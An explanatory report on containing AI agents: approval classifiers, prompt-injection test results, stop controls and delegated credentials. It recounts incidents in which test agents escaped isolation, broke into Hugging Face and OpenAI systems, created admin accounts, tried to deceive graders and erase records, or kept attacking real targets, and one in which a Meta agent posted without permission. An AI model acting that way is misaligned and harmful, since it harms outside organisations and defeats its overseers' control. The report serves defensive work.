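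Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 overreach. On average, the approver would miss 1.7 of the overreaching actions (17%) and block about 40 of the 9,990 harmless ones (0.4%). The fast filter alone, which missed 6.6% of overreaching actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, would miss about 0.7 overreaching actions and block about 849 harmless ones.

| | Overreaching actions that pass | Overreaching actions stopped | Harmless actions blocked |
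|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | About 1 | About 9 | About 849 |
| Fast filter and slower step | About 2 | About 8 | About 40 |

The slower step lets through about one more overreaching action and avoids some 800 false alarms, but about five in six of the remaining blocks are still false alarms. These are tolerable because the agent usually just retries, without interrupting a person. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only nine misses in 52 cases, and a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30% would fit the data.

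In the later experiment, the approver blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, compared with 13.6% for the testers themselves. But those commands were clearly dangerous, and commands are harder to judge when the instructions are unclear. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test that deliberately left unclear what the user had authorised. Auto mode missed 81% of overreaching actions, partly because some never reached the classifier. It still missed 70% of those that needed the classifier's review.

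An operator can reduce this ambiguity by stating exactly what an agent may change. Anthropic now uses auto mode by default in most of its products, but it still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Resistance to prompt injection

An approver has less to catch if the model rarely follows hidden instructions. Claude models have become much more resistant to prompt injection. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) report results from Gray Swan's tests, which can be compared with the figures for Opus 4.7.

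| Model | Success on one attempt | Success after repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | 20.0% after 15 |

Gray Swan has more than one test, so the slightly higher single-attempt figure for Opus 5 doesn't mean it is weaker than Opus 4.7. The previous model, Opus 4.8, reached 5.5% after 15 attempts on the test used for Opus 5. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's report on two later models, says resistance improved again in Fable 5.1.

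If 100 attempts each had an independent 0.1% chance of success, at least one would succeed 9.5% of the time. The actual figure for Opus 4.7 is lower, probably because every attempt fails on some tasks, but it is still more than 50 times the single-attempt rate. An intruder who can write to a company's logs for a whole weekend may get thousands of attempts, so the single-attempt rate would understate the risk.

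The agent's environment also greatly affects how often attacks succeed. According to VentureBeat, an attack on Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model controlled a computer through its graphical interface, 200 attempts gave a success rate of 57.1%, even with safeguards on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 in a browser succeeded 3.7% of the time without auto mode and never in 129 test scenarios with it.

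Anthropic also commissioned tests from a company called Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on. Against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's own automatic reviewer, 5.83% of attempts succeeded. These results are encouraging, but the attackers prepared the scenarios against an older Claude model and didn't adapt them to the newer ones.

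Testing a model against more attacks doesn't always make it safer. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a small model on successful attacks from two automated tools. In the hardest test, new attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against the version trained on 7,132 attacks, but on only 11 of 40 against the version trained on 4,282. The researchers think the larger set mostly repeated the same few tricks in different words. A vendor's claim to have tested thousands of attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the vendor also shows how varied they were.

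### Permissions for an incident-response agent

A security team can combine these controls by deciding in advance how much approval each kind of action needs. The limits in this example are invented, and a hospital or a bank would choose different ones.

| Approval needed | What the agent may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Read login records, network logs and copies of files from affected machines | No access to stored passwords; no way to send data outside the company |
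| Given in advance | Suspend an ordinary employee's account or disconnect a laptop from the network | At most five an hour across all agents; each step reverses after an hour unless a person extends it |
| One person | Suspend an administrator's account, isolate a server or exceed the hourly limit | The responder on duty sees the exact target, the evidence and the likely effect |
| Two people | Wipe a machine, replace the payment system's keys or send evidence to an outside firm | Each reviews the request separately; approval covers only that action and expires after 15 minutes |
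| Not available to the agent | Change its own permissions, alter logs or turn off monitoring | Staff do this themselves, through a separate system |

Suppose an intruder steals an employee's password at two in the morning. The agent detects logins from two distant countries within ten minutes, suspends the account and disconnects the employee's laptop. It can do this without waking anyone for approval, and if it is wrong, one person loses access for an hour. It then finds that the intruder has also used an administrator's account. Suspending that account could lock out the people responding to the intrusion, so the agent asks the responder on duty to approve the suspension.

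The steps approved in advance need particular care because, under David C's rule of thumb, an agent that reads text written by an intruder would have no rights over live systems. One way to follow the rule is to let the agent that reads the logs pass on only an account number and a reason from a fixed list. Separate code then checks the login system's records before suspending the account.

An intruder could still fake suspicious logins to get employees locked out. The limit keeps that damage to five accounts or laptops an hour if the system counts all the agents' actions together. If each of 20 agents had its own limit of five, the intruder could cut off 100 an hour.

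Requiring two people adds little if neither reads the request. If each reviewer independently caught 13.6% of dangerous actions, as the testers did, the chance that at least one of them would catch a given action is:

1 − (1 − 0.136)² ≈ 25%

If each caught 90%, the chance would be 99%. The team should therefore keep such requests rare and show reviewers what will change and, if possible, how to undo it. As in the experiment, it can also occasionally insert a request that reviewers should refuse, in a form that can't run even if approved. If reviewers approve it, the team can cut the number of requests or stop the agent from taking the riskiest actions.

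## Detecting a failure of isolation and stopping the agent

Permissions and approvals work only while an agent's requests pass through the software that checks them. An agent that gets past its isolation may reach systems that don't require approval, so somebody has to notice and stop it. Security teams already have a procedure for human intruders, and it also works for agents if the operator has prepared each step.

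| Step | What staff do | What they need beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Notice activity that should not occur | Logs the agent can't alter; a list of the destinations and actions each task permits |
| Triage | Decide whether the alert is real and how serious it is | Someone on call at all hours who can look up what the agent was asked to do |
| Pause | Stop the agent and any related runs | A tested control outside the agent's environment; named people with authority to use it |
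| Revocation | Cancel tokens, keys and accounts | A list of every credential the agent could read or create |
| Preservation of evidence | Copy memory, disks and logs | Storage the agent can't reach; a way to freeze a machine without erasing it |
| Rebuild | Replace affected machines with clean ones | Clean copies stored elsewhere; a test that the gap is closed; someone who approves the restart |

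In practice the steps overlap. Staff may cancel a token before they fully understand an alert, and they should copy a machine's memory before switching the machine off, because the memory's contents are lost when the power goes off. OpenAI's responders went through most of these steps twice in July 2026. After the first attempt, the agents got out again within two days.

### Early warnings at OpenAI

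The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, so it relied heavily on isolation.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the first known sign to 20 April, when an agent wrote an unexpected file to a shared internal service. On 26 May, agents in training runs gained unauthorised access to the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity around the same time, but nobody treated it as a containment failure.

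On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. But the activity was outside what the test allowed. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like attackers, so responders need to know exactly which systems the test covers.

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the shared service. The next day, responders discovered that agents had administrator rights over it. They took it offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running about five and a half hours after they opened the incident. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see the significance of the communication between agents. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, soon after testing resumed, agents reached the internet again.

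The rebuild had replaced the service but not the model. The unreleased research model behind most of the later intrusion had trained while agents had unauthorised internet access. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around limits on their environment. Replacing servers doesn't remove behaviour a model has learned, so whoever approves a restart should also consider whether to let the same model run again.

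OpenAI's records also suggest that being stuck on a task for a long time is an easily checked warning sign. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join these discussions the longer they worked. An operator with few people to review alerts could start with agents that have been stuck for a long time.

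### The intrusion and its discovery

From 11 to 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. They ran code on 41 of its production workers, which are servers that process datasets, and took full control of at least one machine. They also obtained credentials and some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to administrator access across several clusters, or groups of connected machines.

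Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a language model that sorts security alerts and connects related ones. The company closed the entry point, replaced the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing other secrets as a precaution. It found no tampering with its public models or datasets. The intrusion had begun on a Saturday, and the company also changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

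Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was running the agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in its research network. Agents were attacking OpenAI's systems, and nothing in the alert indicated that Hugging Face was involved. Two hours and 40 minutes later, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the early hours of 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Later that day, OpenAI and Hugging Face established that they were probably investigating the same incident.

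| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First security alert, 27 June | OpenAI begins stopping the tests, 19 July | 22 days |
| Agents reach the internet again, 8 July | The alert that led to the shutdown, 19 July | 11 and a half days |
| First command on a Hugging Face server, 11 July | The same alert | Almost 8 days |
| The alert on 19 July | OpenAI begins stopping the tests | 5 hours 34 minutes |
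| OpenAI's teams report the research model's whole family shut down, 23 July | They find and stop one more version, 29 July | 6 days |

The longest delays came before 19 July. A faster response that afternoon would have helped, but it could have done little for Hugging Face, which had already stopped the intrusion.

### Where the accounts differ

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. The later report shows that the team detected the attack on OpenAI's own network but did not link its agents to Hugging Face until the next day. The report also says that OpenAI stopped the tests "shortly after" investigating the alert, but its table of events shows the two were more than five hours apart.

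Some of the dates also conflict. OpenAI's report says it first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* gives 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* says the campaign lasted four and a half days, longer than the period from 11 to 13 July. The longer figure probably includes preparation, since OpenAI's agents were already using other companies' services on 9 July.

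It is also unclear when Hugging Face noticed the attack. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended on 13 July, Hugging Face detected it on the first day. But Hugging Face's statement, published on a Thursday, puts the detection "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July or later.

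OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to independently review events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review does not cover the June alert or the response on 19 July. For those, the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account, though the company also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its key findings.

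### OpenAI's remedies

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and began requiring microVMs for the research environment involved, with all outgoing traffic denied at first. Five days later, it stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. It has since added more permanent network restrictions, sensors on host machines, and tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate program should touch.

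OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning. Another model reads an agent's written reasoning and tool calls and flags signs of cheating, data theft or attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a system that ends a test automatically when nobody answers.

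Under this rule, the responders on 27 June would have had to show that the alert was false, not just trace it to a known test. If the alert on 19 July had triggered the same rule immediately, the pause would have been due by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

Some pauses will turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose that a needless pause wastes $20,000 in computing and staff time, while an escape would cost $2 million. If *q* is the chance that the alert is real, and a pause would prevent the damage, pausing is worthwhile when:

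*q* × $2,000,000 > $20,000

The team should pause the run if there is more than a 1% chance that the alert is real. If staff waited until they were fairly sure, they would stop far too few runs.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents were on the internet for about three days before they first obtained data from Hugging Face's servers. They also wrote openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automated graders. Some tried to erase or alter their records, but OpenAI saw no attempt that changed the logs its monitors read. However, OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident, and the monitoring may work less well on a new kind of misbehaviour or a model that reveals less of its reasoning. The estimate also doesn't cover how staff would respond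 to the alert, and in June they had received one without stopping the run.

The METR and Redwood researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve, according to Axios. OpenAI is also changing its training so that models learn to respect limits and get less reward for exploiting weaknesses in their environment.

### Faulty configuration at Anthropic

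OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents that Anthropic found among 141,006 test runs. In each, Claude had to break into a fictional target and was told that it had no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had left it connected to the internet. Claude reached the real systems of three organisations without breaking out of any containment.

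In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and access to a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, code that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 real systems, and the model got into a security company's infrastructure. In the third, an unreleased research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Opus 4.7 reached the same conclusion in all four of its runs but kept going, so operators can't count on an agent to stop itself.

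The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It had found all three incidents by the next day and began notifying the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything.

The first review missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the AI agent the company had relied on to search for relevant records overlooked some of them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this search flagged, about 2% of the total. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

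Broken isolation and faulty configuration leave different evidence. OpenAI's agents had to defeat working controls, which produced alerts, a crash and unexplained administrator accounts. At Anthropic, faulty configuration left the internet connection open, so there was no breakout attempt for a monitor to detect. A stronger sandbox with the same open connection would not have helped. Anthropic says checking every possible route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

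Operators sometimes allow an agent internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute did so in tests where Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. A monitor that checks only for unexpected connections would miss such actions, so it also needs to check what the agent does over permitted connections.

A configuration error doesn't fully excuse a model's behavior. In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August, it also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

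### Meta's internal agent

An agent can cause a serious incident without leaving its permitted environment. In March 2026, an AI agent at Meta posted incorrect technical advice on an internal forum without an engineer's permission. The post led an employee to expose sensitive company and user data to unauthorised staff for about two hours, according to NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data*. Meta classed the incident as SEV1, its second-highest severity level.

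Neither a sandbox nor an egress rule would have prevented this, because the agent had access to the forum and a person made the harmful change. Stopping the agent after its post wouldn't have closed the exposure either, because someone still had to find and reverse the employee's change. A monitor might have caught the unapproved post, but would have had more trouble recognising bad advice. An alarm triggered when many more people suddenly gained access to the data would probably have been more useful.

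### When isolation hides the agent

Isolation can also prevent security staff from seeing what an agent does. Many companies install endpoint detection and response software on employees' computers to monitor programs and files for signs of an attack. When Anthropic put Claude Cowork in a virtual machine (VM), this software could no longer monitor the activity inside it, so the whole VM looked like one program to the security team.

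Anthropic lets administrators retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't equivalent to live monitoring. If a company collected the logs once an hour, the delay before anyone could see an event would average 30 minutes and could reach an hour. A team that then followed OpenAI's 30-minute rule might not pause the agent until 90 minutes after the event. Exported logs help investigators reconstruct what happened, but they can't block an action in progress.

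One solution is to install a sensor inside the VM to monitor individual programs and files, but an agent that took control of the VM could switch the sensor off or feed it false information. The sensor also needs a connection to the outside and perhaps a credential, and an attacker could try to exploit either.

The operator can also monitor the agent from outside the VM. The host can record changes to shared files, the proxy network requests, and the harness tool calls. An agent confined to the VM can't easily alter these records, though they reveal little about what happens between requests. For sensitive work, it makes sense to use both kinds of monitoring and to treat it as an alert if the sensor inside the VM suddenly stops reporting. The outside records should go straight to the security team without anyone having to collect them. A company that can't monitor the VM live should give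 the agent in it less access.

### What a stop control has to reach

Closing an agent's window may end the conversation but leave much of its work running.

| What may continue | Why it matters | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Running processes | A command can outlast the agent loop that started it | Freeze the whole container or VM from the host |
| Sub-agents | They may run on other machines with their own tokens | Label each one with its parent task and stop everything with that label |
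| Scheduled jobs | They can start the agent again hours later | Suspend the schedule as well as the current run |
| Tokens and accounts | A copied token works from elsewhere, and the agent may have created new accounts | Refuse renewals, cancel existing tokens and search for new accounts |
| Saved memory and files | A hidden instruction can return when a new session loads them | Isolate them until someone has checked them |

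If an agent has copied the key used to sign tokens, it can make new ones after the operator cancels the old ones, so the operator has to replace the signing key too. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that on 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model used key material left behind by earlier agents to create a new administrator credential. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry date, so they keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires. With 15-minute tokens, an agent can keep its access for up to 15 minutes after cancellation unless the operator cuts the network connection first.

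Stopping one run may also leave others going with the same problem. The agents in the July incident came from many separate test runs, so ending any one of them would have achieved little. OpenAI is building a tool that can stop all tests of a given type or all tests using a given kind of agent. Such a tool depends on an accurate inventory, and OpenAI's staff overlooked an extra version of the research model until 29 July, possibly because it had low traffic.

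The stop control should run outside the agent's environment, under credentials the agent can't read. OpenAI warns that agents may attack the controls, so a second method is worth having, such as cutting power or network access to the machines. Neither method removes access the agent has already gained at another company. The operator has to warn that company quickly so its staff can remove the access.

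### What an abrupt stop can break

If staff stop the purchasing agent after it sends a payment but before it records the payment, the next agent may pay the same invoice again. Stopping an agent halfway through a database update can leave some records in the new format and others in the old one. Stopping a shared service also affects everyone else who uses it. OpenAI said in its first statement that its stricter controls slowed its research.

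Stopping the incident-response agent can also cause problems with its one-hour blocks. If staff stop the agent at half past two in the morning and nobody extends its block on the intruder's laptop, the laptop may be back on the network by three. If the agent was supposed to restore the connection, an innocent employee may stay locked out. Separate software should therefore manage the timer, and the person on duty should receive a list of every temporary block when the agent is stopped.

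Operators can reduce the damage by giving each payment a unique number, so the payment system rejects duplicates, and by grouping database changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. The harness can record each step before it starts and when it finishes, so staff can see what was in progress when the agent stopped.

A gentle stop lets the agent finish its current step, then blocks any further steps. This suits an agent that has become confused or too expensive to run, but not one that may be stealing data, because its current step could be the theft. If theft is possible, staff should cut the agent's network access, freeze it and repair the unfinished work afterwards. They can practise both kinds of stop on harmless tasks, then check that no sub-agent, scheduled job or token remains active.

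## Credentials that tie an agent to its operator

When Hugging Face announced the July 2026 intrusion, it did not know who was running the agents that had broken in. Credentials rarely help identify intruders, because intruders don't present their own identification. They help in the more common case where an agent has permission to use a service and the provider needs to know whose agent it is.

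Suppose the incident-response agent asks a log store, which keeps records of activity on a company's network, for last night's logins. The log store should be able to establish:

- which running copy, or instance, of the agent is calling
- which person or organisation it is calling for
- what that party has authorised it to do
- when the authority expires
- whether anyone has withdrawn the authority since granting it

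### Shared keys and borrowed logins

Most organisations use credentials that answer few of these questions. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and products, cites figures that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as separate principals. Other organisations let agents use people's credentials.

If ten agents share an API key, the logs can't show which agent did what, and cancelling the key stops all ten. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft of best practices, calls static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity, partly because the keys don't show who is using them.

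If the agent borrows an analyst's login, the log store records whose authority the agent is using. But it also attributes the agent's actions to her, so it might show her reading thousands of files at three in the morning, when she was asleep. The agent also gets all her other rights, perhaps including access to her email.

| Question | Shared API key | Analyst's login | Delegation token |
|---|---|---|---|
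| Which instance? | Unknown | Unknown; the agent looks like the analyst | The named instance |
| For whom? | At most, the team that owns the key | The analyst | The analyst |
| With what authority? | Everything the key allows | Everything the analyst may do | Listed actions at listed services |
| Until when? | Often no end date | Until the session ends | A set time |
| Does it still stand? | Yes, until someone cancels the key for everyone | Yes, until someone locks out the analyst | The service can ask the issuer |

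### Signatures and workload identities

Most of the better methods rely on public-key signatures. The agent's software keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature for a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. If someone changes a single character, the check fails. Unlike a password, the private key never has to leave the machine.

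A signature proves only that the sender controls a key. To connect that key to a name, the service can use a certificate, which is a statement, signed by an issuer it trusts, that the public key belongs to a particular party.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) automates this for running programs, called workloads. Each workload gets a name within its organisation and a short-lived credential. Otsuka and colleagues explain that SPIRE, the standard software for issuing these credentials, first checks facts such as the program's user account, container image and the cloud machine it runs on. A malicious program on the same machine therefore can't get the agent's credential just by requesting it.

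Kasselman and colleagues argue that an agent is a workload and should have exactly one such identifier. They also forbid giving the language model access to the agent's credentials.

With mutual TLS, two workloads exchange certificates when they open an encrypted connection. This identifies only the two ends of that connection. If an egress proxy decrypts the agent's traffic and opens a new connection to the log store, the log store receives the proxy's certificate instead of the agent's. Signing each request solves this problem, provided the proxy doesn't alter the signed parts.

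### Tokens that name two parties

A workload identity shows which program is calling but not whom it is calling for. Companies usually identify that person or organization with OAuth, the system behind many "log in with Google" buttons, in which an authorization server issues tokens to programs. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can swap one token for another.

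The program sends the server a subject token, which represents the person, and can add an actor token, which represents the program. If it sends both, the server can issue a delegation token, whose "sub" field identifies the person and whose "act" field identifies the program. If it sends only the subject token, the result is impersonation, and the service can't distinguish the program from the person. The person's token can also include a "may_act" field listing who may act for them, so the server can refuse anyone else.

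An ordinary OAuth token works for whoever holds it. A token bound to a key also requires a new signature from the private key on every request, so someone who copies only the token can't use it. The signature covers details such as the request's address, the time and a number used only once.

### Identification between companies

Within one company, every service can trust the same authorization server. But an opinion article in The Cipher Brief warns that an agent's identity may not carry over to another company, because that company may not know which organisation is behind the agent.

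One way to tie an agent to its operator is to sign its web requests so that anyone can check the signature against a published key. According to a companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs all its outgoing web requests. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites, checks signatures of this type, so a website can distinguish the real ChatGPT agent from an imitation. But if all the product's users share one signing key, the signature alone won't reveal which customer set the task.

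Verifiable credentials can show who operates an agent. A trusted issuer signs a claim about a person or organization, who can then present it to any service. The service can check the claim without contacting the issuer. For example, a regulator could certify that a key belongs to a licensed water utility, and the utility's agent could give the certificate to a supplier.

These credentials often refer to a decentralised identifier, or DID, which its owner creates from a public key rather than getting from a central authority. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that central registration is a poor fit for agents that are copied and retired at machine speed, across platforms that don't trust one another. They also assume that an attacker can register valid DIDs at negligible cost. A DID lets a service recognise an agent it has dealt with before, but the service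 learns nothing about the operator until someone it trusts issues a credential.

### Standards and drafts in late 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) sets many of the internet's technical standards, and its WIMSE working group covers the identity of workloads.

| Building block | Status |
|---|---|
| SPIFFE workload identities | Published specification, in wide use |
| Token exchange with the "act" field | Adopted IETF standard (RFC 8693) |
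| Tokens bound to a key | Adopted IETF standard (RFC 9449) |
| Signed web requests | Adopted IETF standard (RFC 9421) |
| DIDs and verifiable credentials | Adopted standards of the World Wide Web Consortium; versions designed for agents are still drafts |
| WIMSE identifiers, credentials, mutual TLS and signatures | IETF drafts |
| A framework combining these parts for agents | IETF draft, adopted by the WIMSE group |
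| Delegation chains that a service can verify | Individual draft from June 2026 |

The IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* lists the WIMSE documents. By September, the group had also adopted the framework by Kasselman and colleagues, under a new name. Adoption means a working group will develop a draft, which can still change or fail to become a standard.

Experts disagree about how much still needs to be built. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, by one of the framework's writers, says the industry has "an assembly gap" rather than a standards gap, because the parts already exist and companies only need to combine them. Otsuka and colleagues think agent identity needs a new design. They found no production-ready way for every service along a chain of agents to trace authority back to a person.

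The payments company Block runs SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together in production, which suggests that combining existing standards can work. But according to notes from a July 2026 IETF meeting, the WIMSE draft for signed requests is not aligned with Web Bot Auth, the scheme Cloudflare uses. An agent might therefore need to sign requests one way inside its company and another way on the web.

### An analyst, an orchestrator and a sub-agent

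Suppose an analyst is investigating a suspicious login. She authorises an orchestrator, an agent that divides up work, to gather evidence. The orchestrator then authorises a sub-agent to read one log store for 15 minutes. All three operate within one company and use the same authorization server.

At 10:00, the orchestrator sends the server the analyst's token and its own credential. The server checks that the analyst's token lists the orchestrator under "may_act", then issues the orchestrator a narrower token. At 10:30, the orchestrator sends the server this new token and the sub-agent's credential. The orchestrator can safely handle that credential because it is useless without the sub-agent's private key. The server then issues a third token, bound to the sub-agent's key.

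| Field | Analyst's token | Orchestrator's token | Sub-agent's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person (sub) | Analyst | Analyst | Analyst |
| Current actor (act) | None | Orchestrator 12 | Sub-agent 31 |
| Earlier actor (act within act) | None | None | Orchestrator 12 |
| Services (aud) | All security systems | Login, network and email log stores | Login log store |
| Permissions (scope) | Read logs, export logs, suspend accounts | Read logs, export logs | Read logs |
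| Expiry (exp) | 18:00 | 12:00 | 10:45 |

A token grants every listed permission at every listed service. The orchestrator has two permissions at three services, or six rights in all, while the sub-agent has one. If *R* is the set of rights in a token and *t* its expiry time, each step should satisfy:

*R*(sub-agent) ⊆ *R*(orchestrator) ⊆ *R*(analyst)

*t*(sub-agent) ≤ *t*(orchestrator) ≤ *t*(analyst)

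The token exchange standard doesn't enforce either rule, so the company has to configure its server to enforce both. For instance, if the orchestrator requested another 15-minute token at 11:55, that token could last until 12:10, ten minutes after the orchestrator's own authority ended. The server should make it expire at 12:00.

When the sub-agent asks for last night's logins, the log store checks that:

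1. The company's server signed the token, and nobody has altered it.
2. The token is for this log store and has not expired.
3. The permissions cover the request. The sub-agent may read logs but not export them.
4. The sub-agent signed the request with the key named in the token.
5. The log store's own rules allow this analyst and this sub-agent to read these records.
6. The server has not withdrawn the authority.

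The log store should record the orchestrator's name but must not use it to decide whether to grant access, because earlier actors are for information only under the standard by Jones and colleagues. The log store also can't independently confirm that the orchestrator took part, so it has to rely on the server's record of the chain.

That is reasonable within one company but less so when a chain crosses several. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard lacks common rules for preserving and checking a chain across multiple exchanges. Their draft offers six options, which differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to fill in the "act" field and classify the actor. At present, a service may receive only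 a name, with no indication of whether it belongs to an AI agent or a person.

### Revoking the chain from the top

Suppose the analyst realises at 10:35 that she gave the orchestrator the wrong task, and withdraws its authority. The server stops issuing tokens to the orchestrator, but the sub-agent can keep reading logs until 10:45. Exchanging a token creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling the first doesn't automatically cancel the second.

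The log store could check with the server before answering each request, so the sub-agent would lose access immediately. But each check would add a delay, and the log store couldn't safely answer requests while the server was down. If the log store reused each of the server's replies for a minute, the sub-agent could keep its access for up to a minute after the withdrawal. The server could also notify services when it cancels a token.

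All these methods require the server to identify which tokens came from the one the analyst cancelled. ASD and its partners recommend recording these chains of grants and giving every delegation an expiry time.

*Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (Saavedra Martinez, 2026) proposes that the service itself check the whole chain of signed grants between the agent and a trusted source. The agent presents every grant, and the service refuses the request if any of them is invalid, too broad or withdrawn. This could work between companies that share no server, but it requires more of each service, which would need up-to-date information about grants from several organisations.

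### From IDs for AI systems to a registry

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out an early version of the idea. It compares an AI system's ID to an aircraft's tail number, which people can use to look up the aircraft's maintenance history. The IDs would apply to instances, each roughly one chat session. An ID could include the name of the company running the system, its past incidents and the instances it had created. If one instance launched thousands of others to spread propaganda, investigators could trace them to the original.

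They also described three threats to an ID: someone might alter it in transit, forge one in another company's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different instance. Encryption largely prevents alteration, and the issuer's signature largely prevents forgery. A token bound to a key makes it much harder to attach an ID to a different instance, because that instance would also need the private key.

Later proposals put more emphasis on who authorised the agent. One of them, authenticated delegation, extends OAuth with credentials specific to agents and translates permissions written in ordinary language into access rules. Saavedra Martinez says its tokens link a person to an agent and set what the agent may do and for how long.

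The principle of traceable identity in the report by Bengio and colleagues calls for unique identifiers and credentials that have limited scope, expire and can't be transferred by the agent. Under this principle, the model's developer should report major changes to the model, and the operator should then have the agent's identity checked again. Cloud companies should bind credentials to the environment where the agent runs, so that a stolen copy won't work elsewhere. Google Cloud already does this for agents on one of its platforms.

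The Five Eyes guidance is the strictest. It recommends that an organisation give each agent its own key, and also keep a trusted registry of its agents and deny access to any agent or key not in it.

| Proposal | What it identifies | Link to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | One instance of an AI system | Optional information in the ID |
| Authenticated delegation | An agent and the person who authorised it | Part of the token |
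| Bengio and colleagues | An agent, its authority and whom it acts for | Required, through scoped credentials |
| ASD and its partners | Each agent in an organisation | The organisation's own registry and keys |

Chan and colleagues thought services should still admit AI systems without an ID, but perhaps limit how often those systems can make requests. That is sensible for a public website, whose visitors may use agents from thousands of companies. But on an organisation's own network, staff can find out which agents should be there, and an unlisted one may be an intruder or a forgotten experiment.

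A registry is useful only if it is accurate, so ASD and its partners advise comparing it regularly with the agents that are running. Suppose a registry lists 200 agents and 230 are running, with 190 appearing in both groups. Staff then need to check the ten listed agents that aren't running and identify or stop the 40 running agents that aren't listed. Each entry should name a person responsible for the agent.

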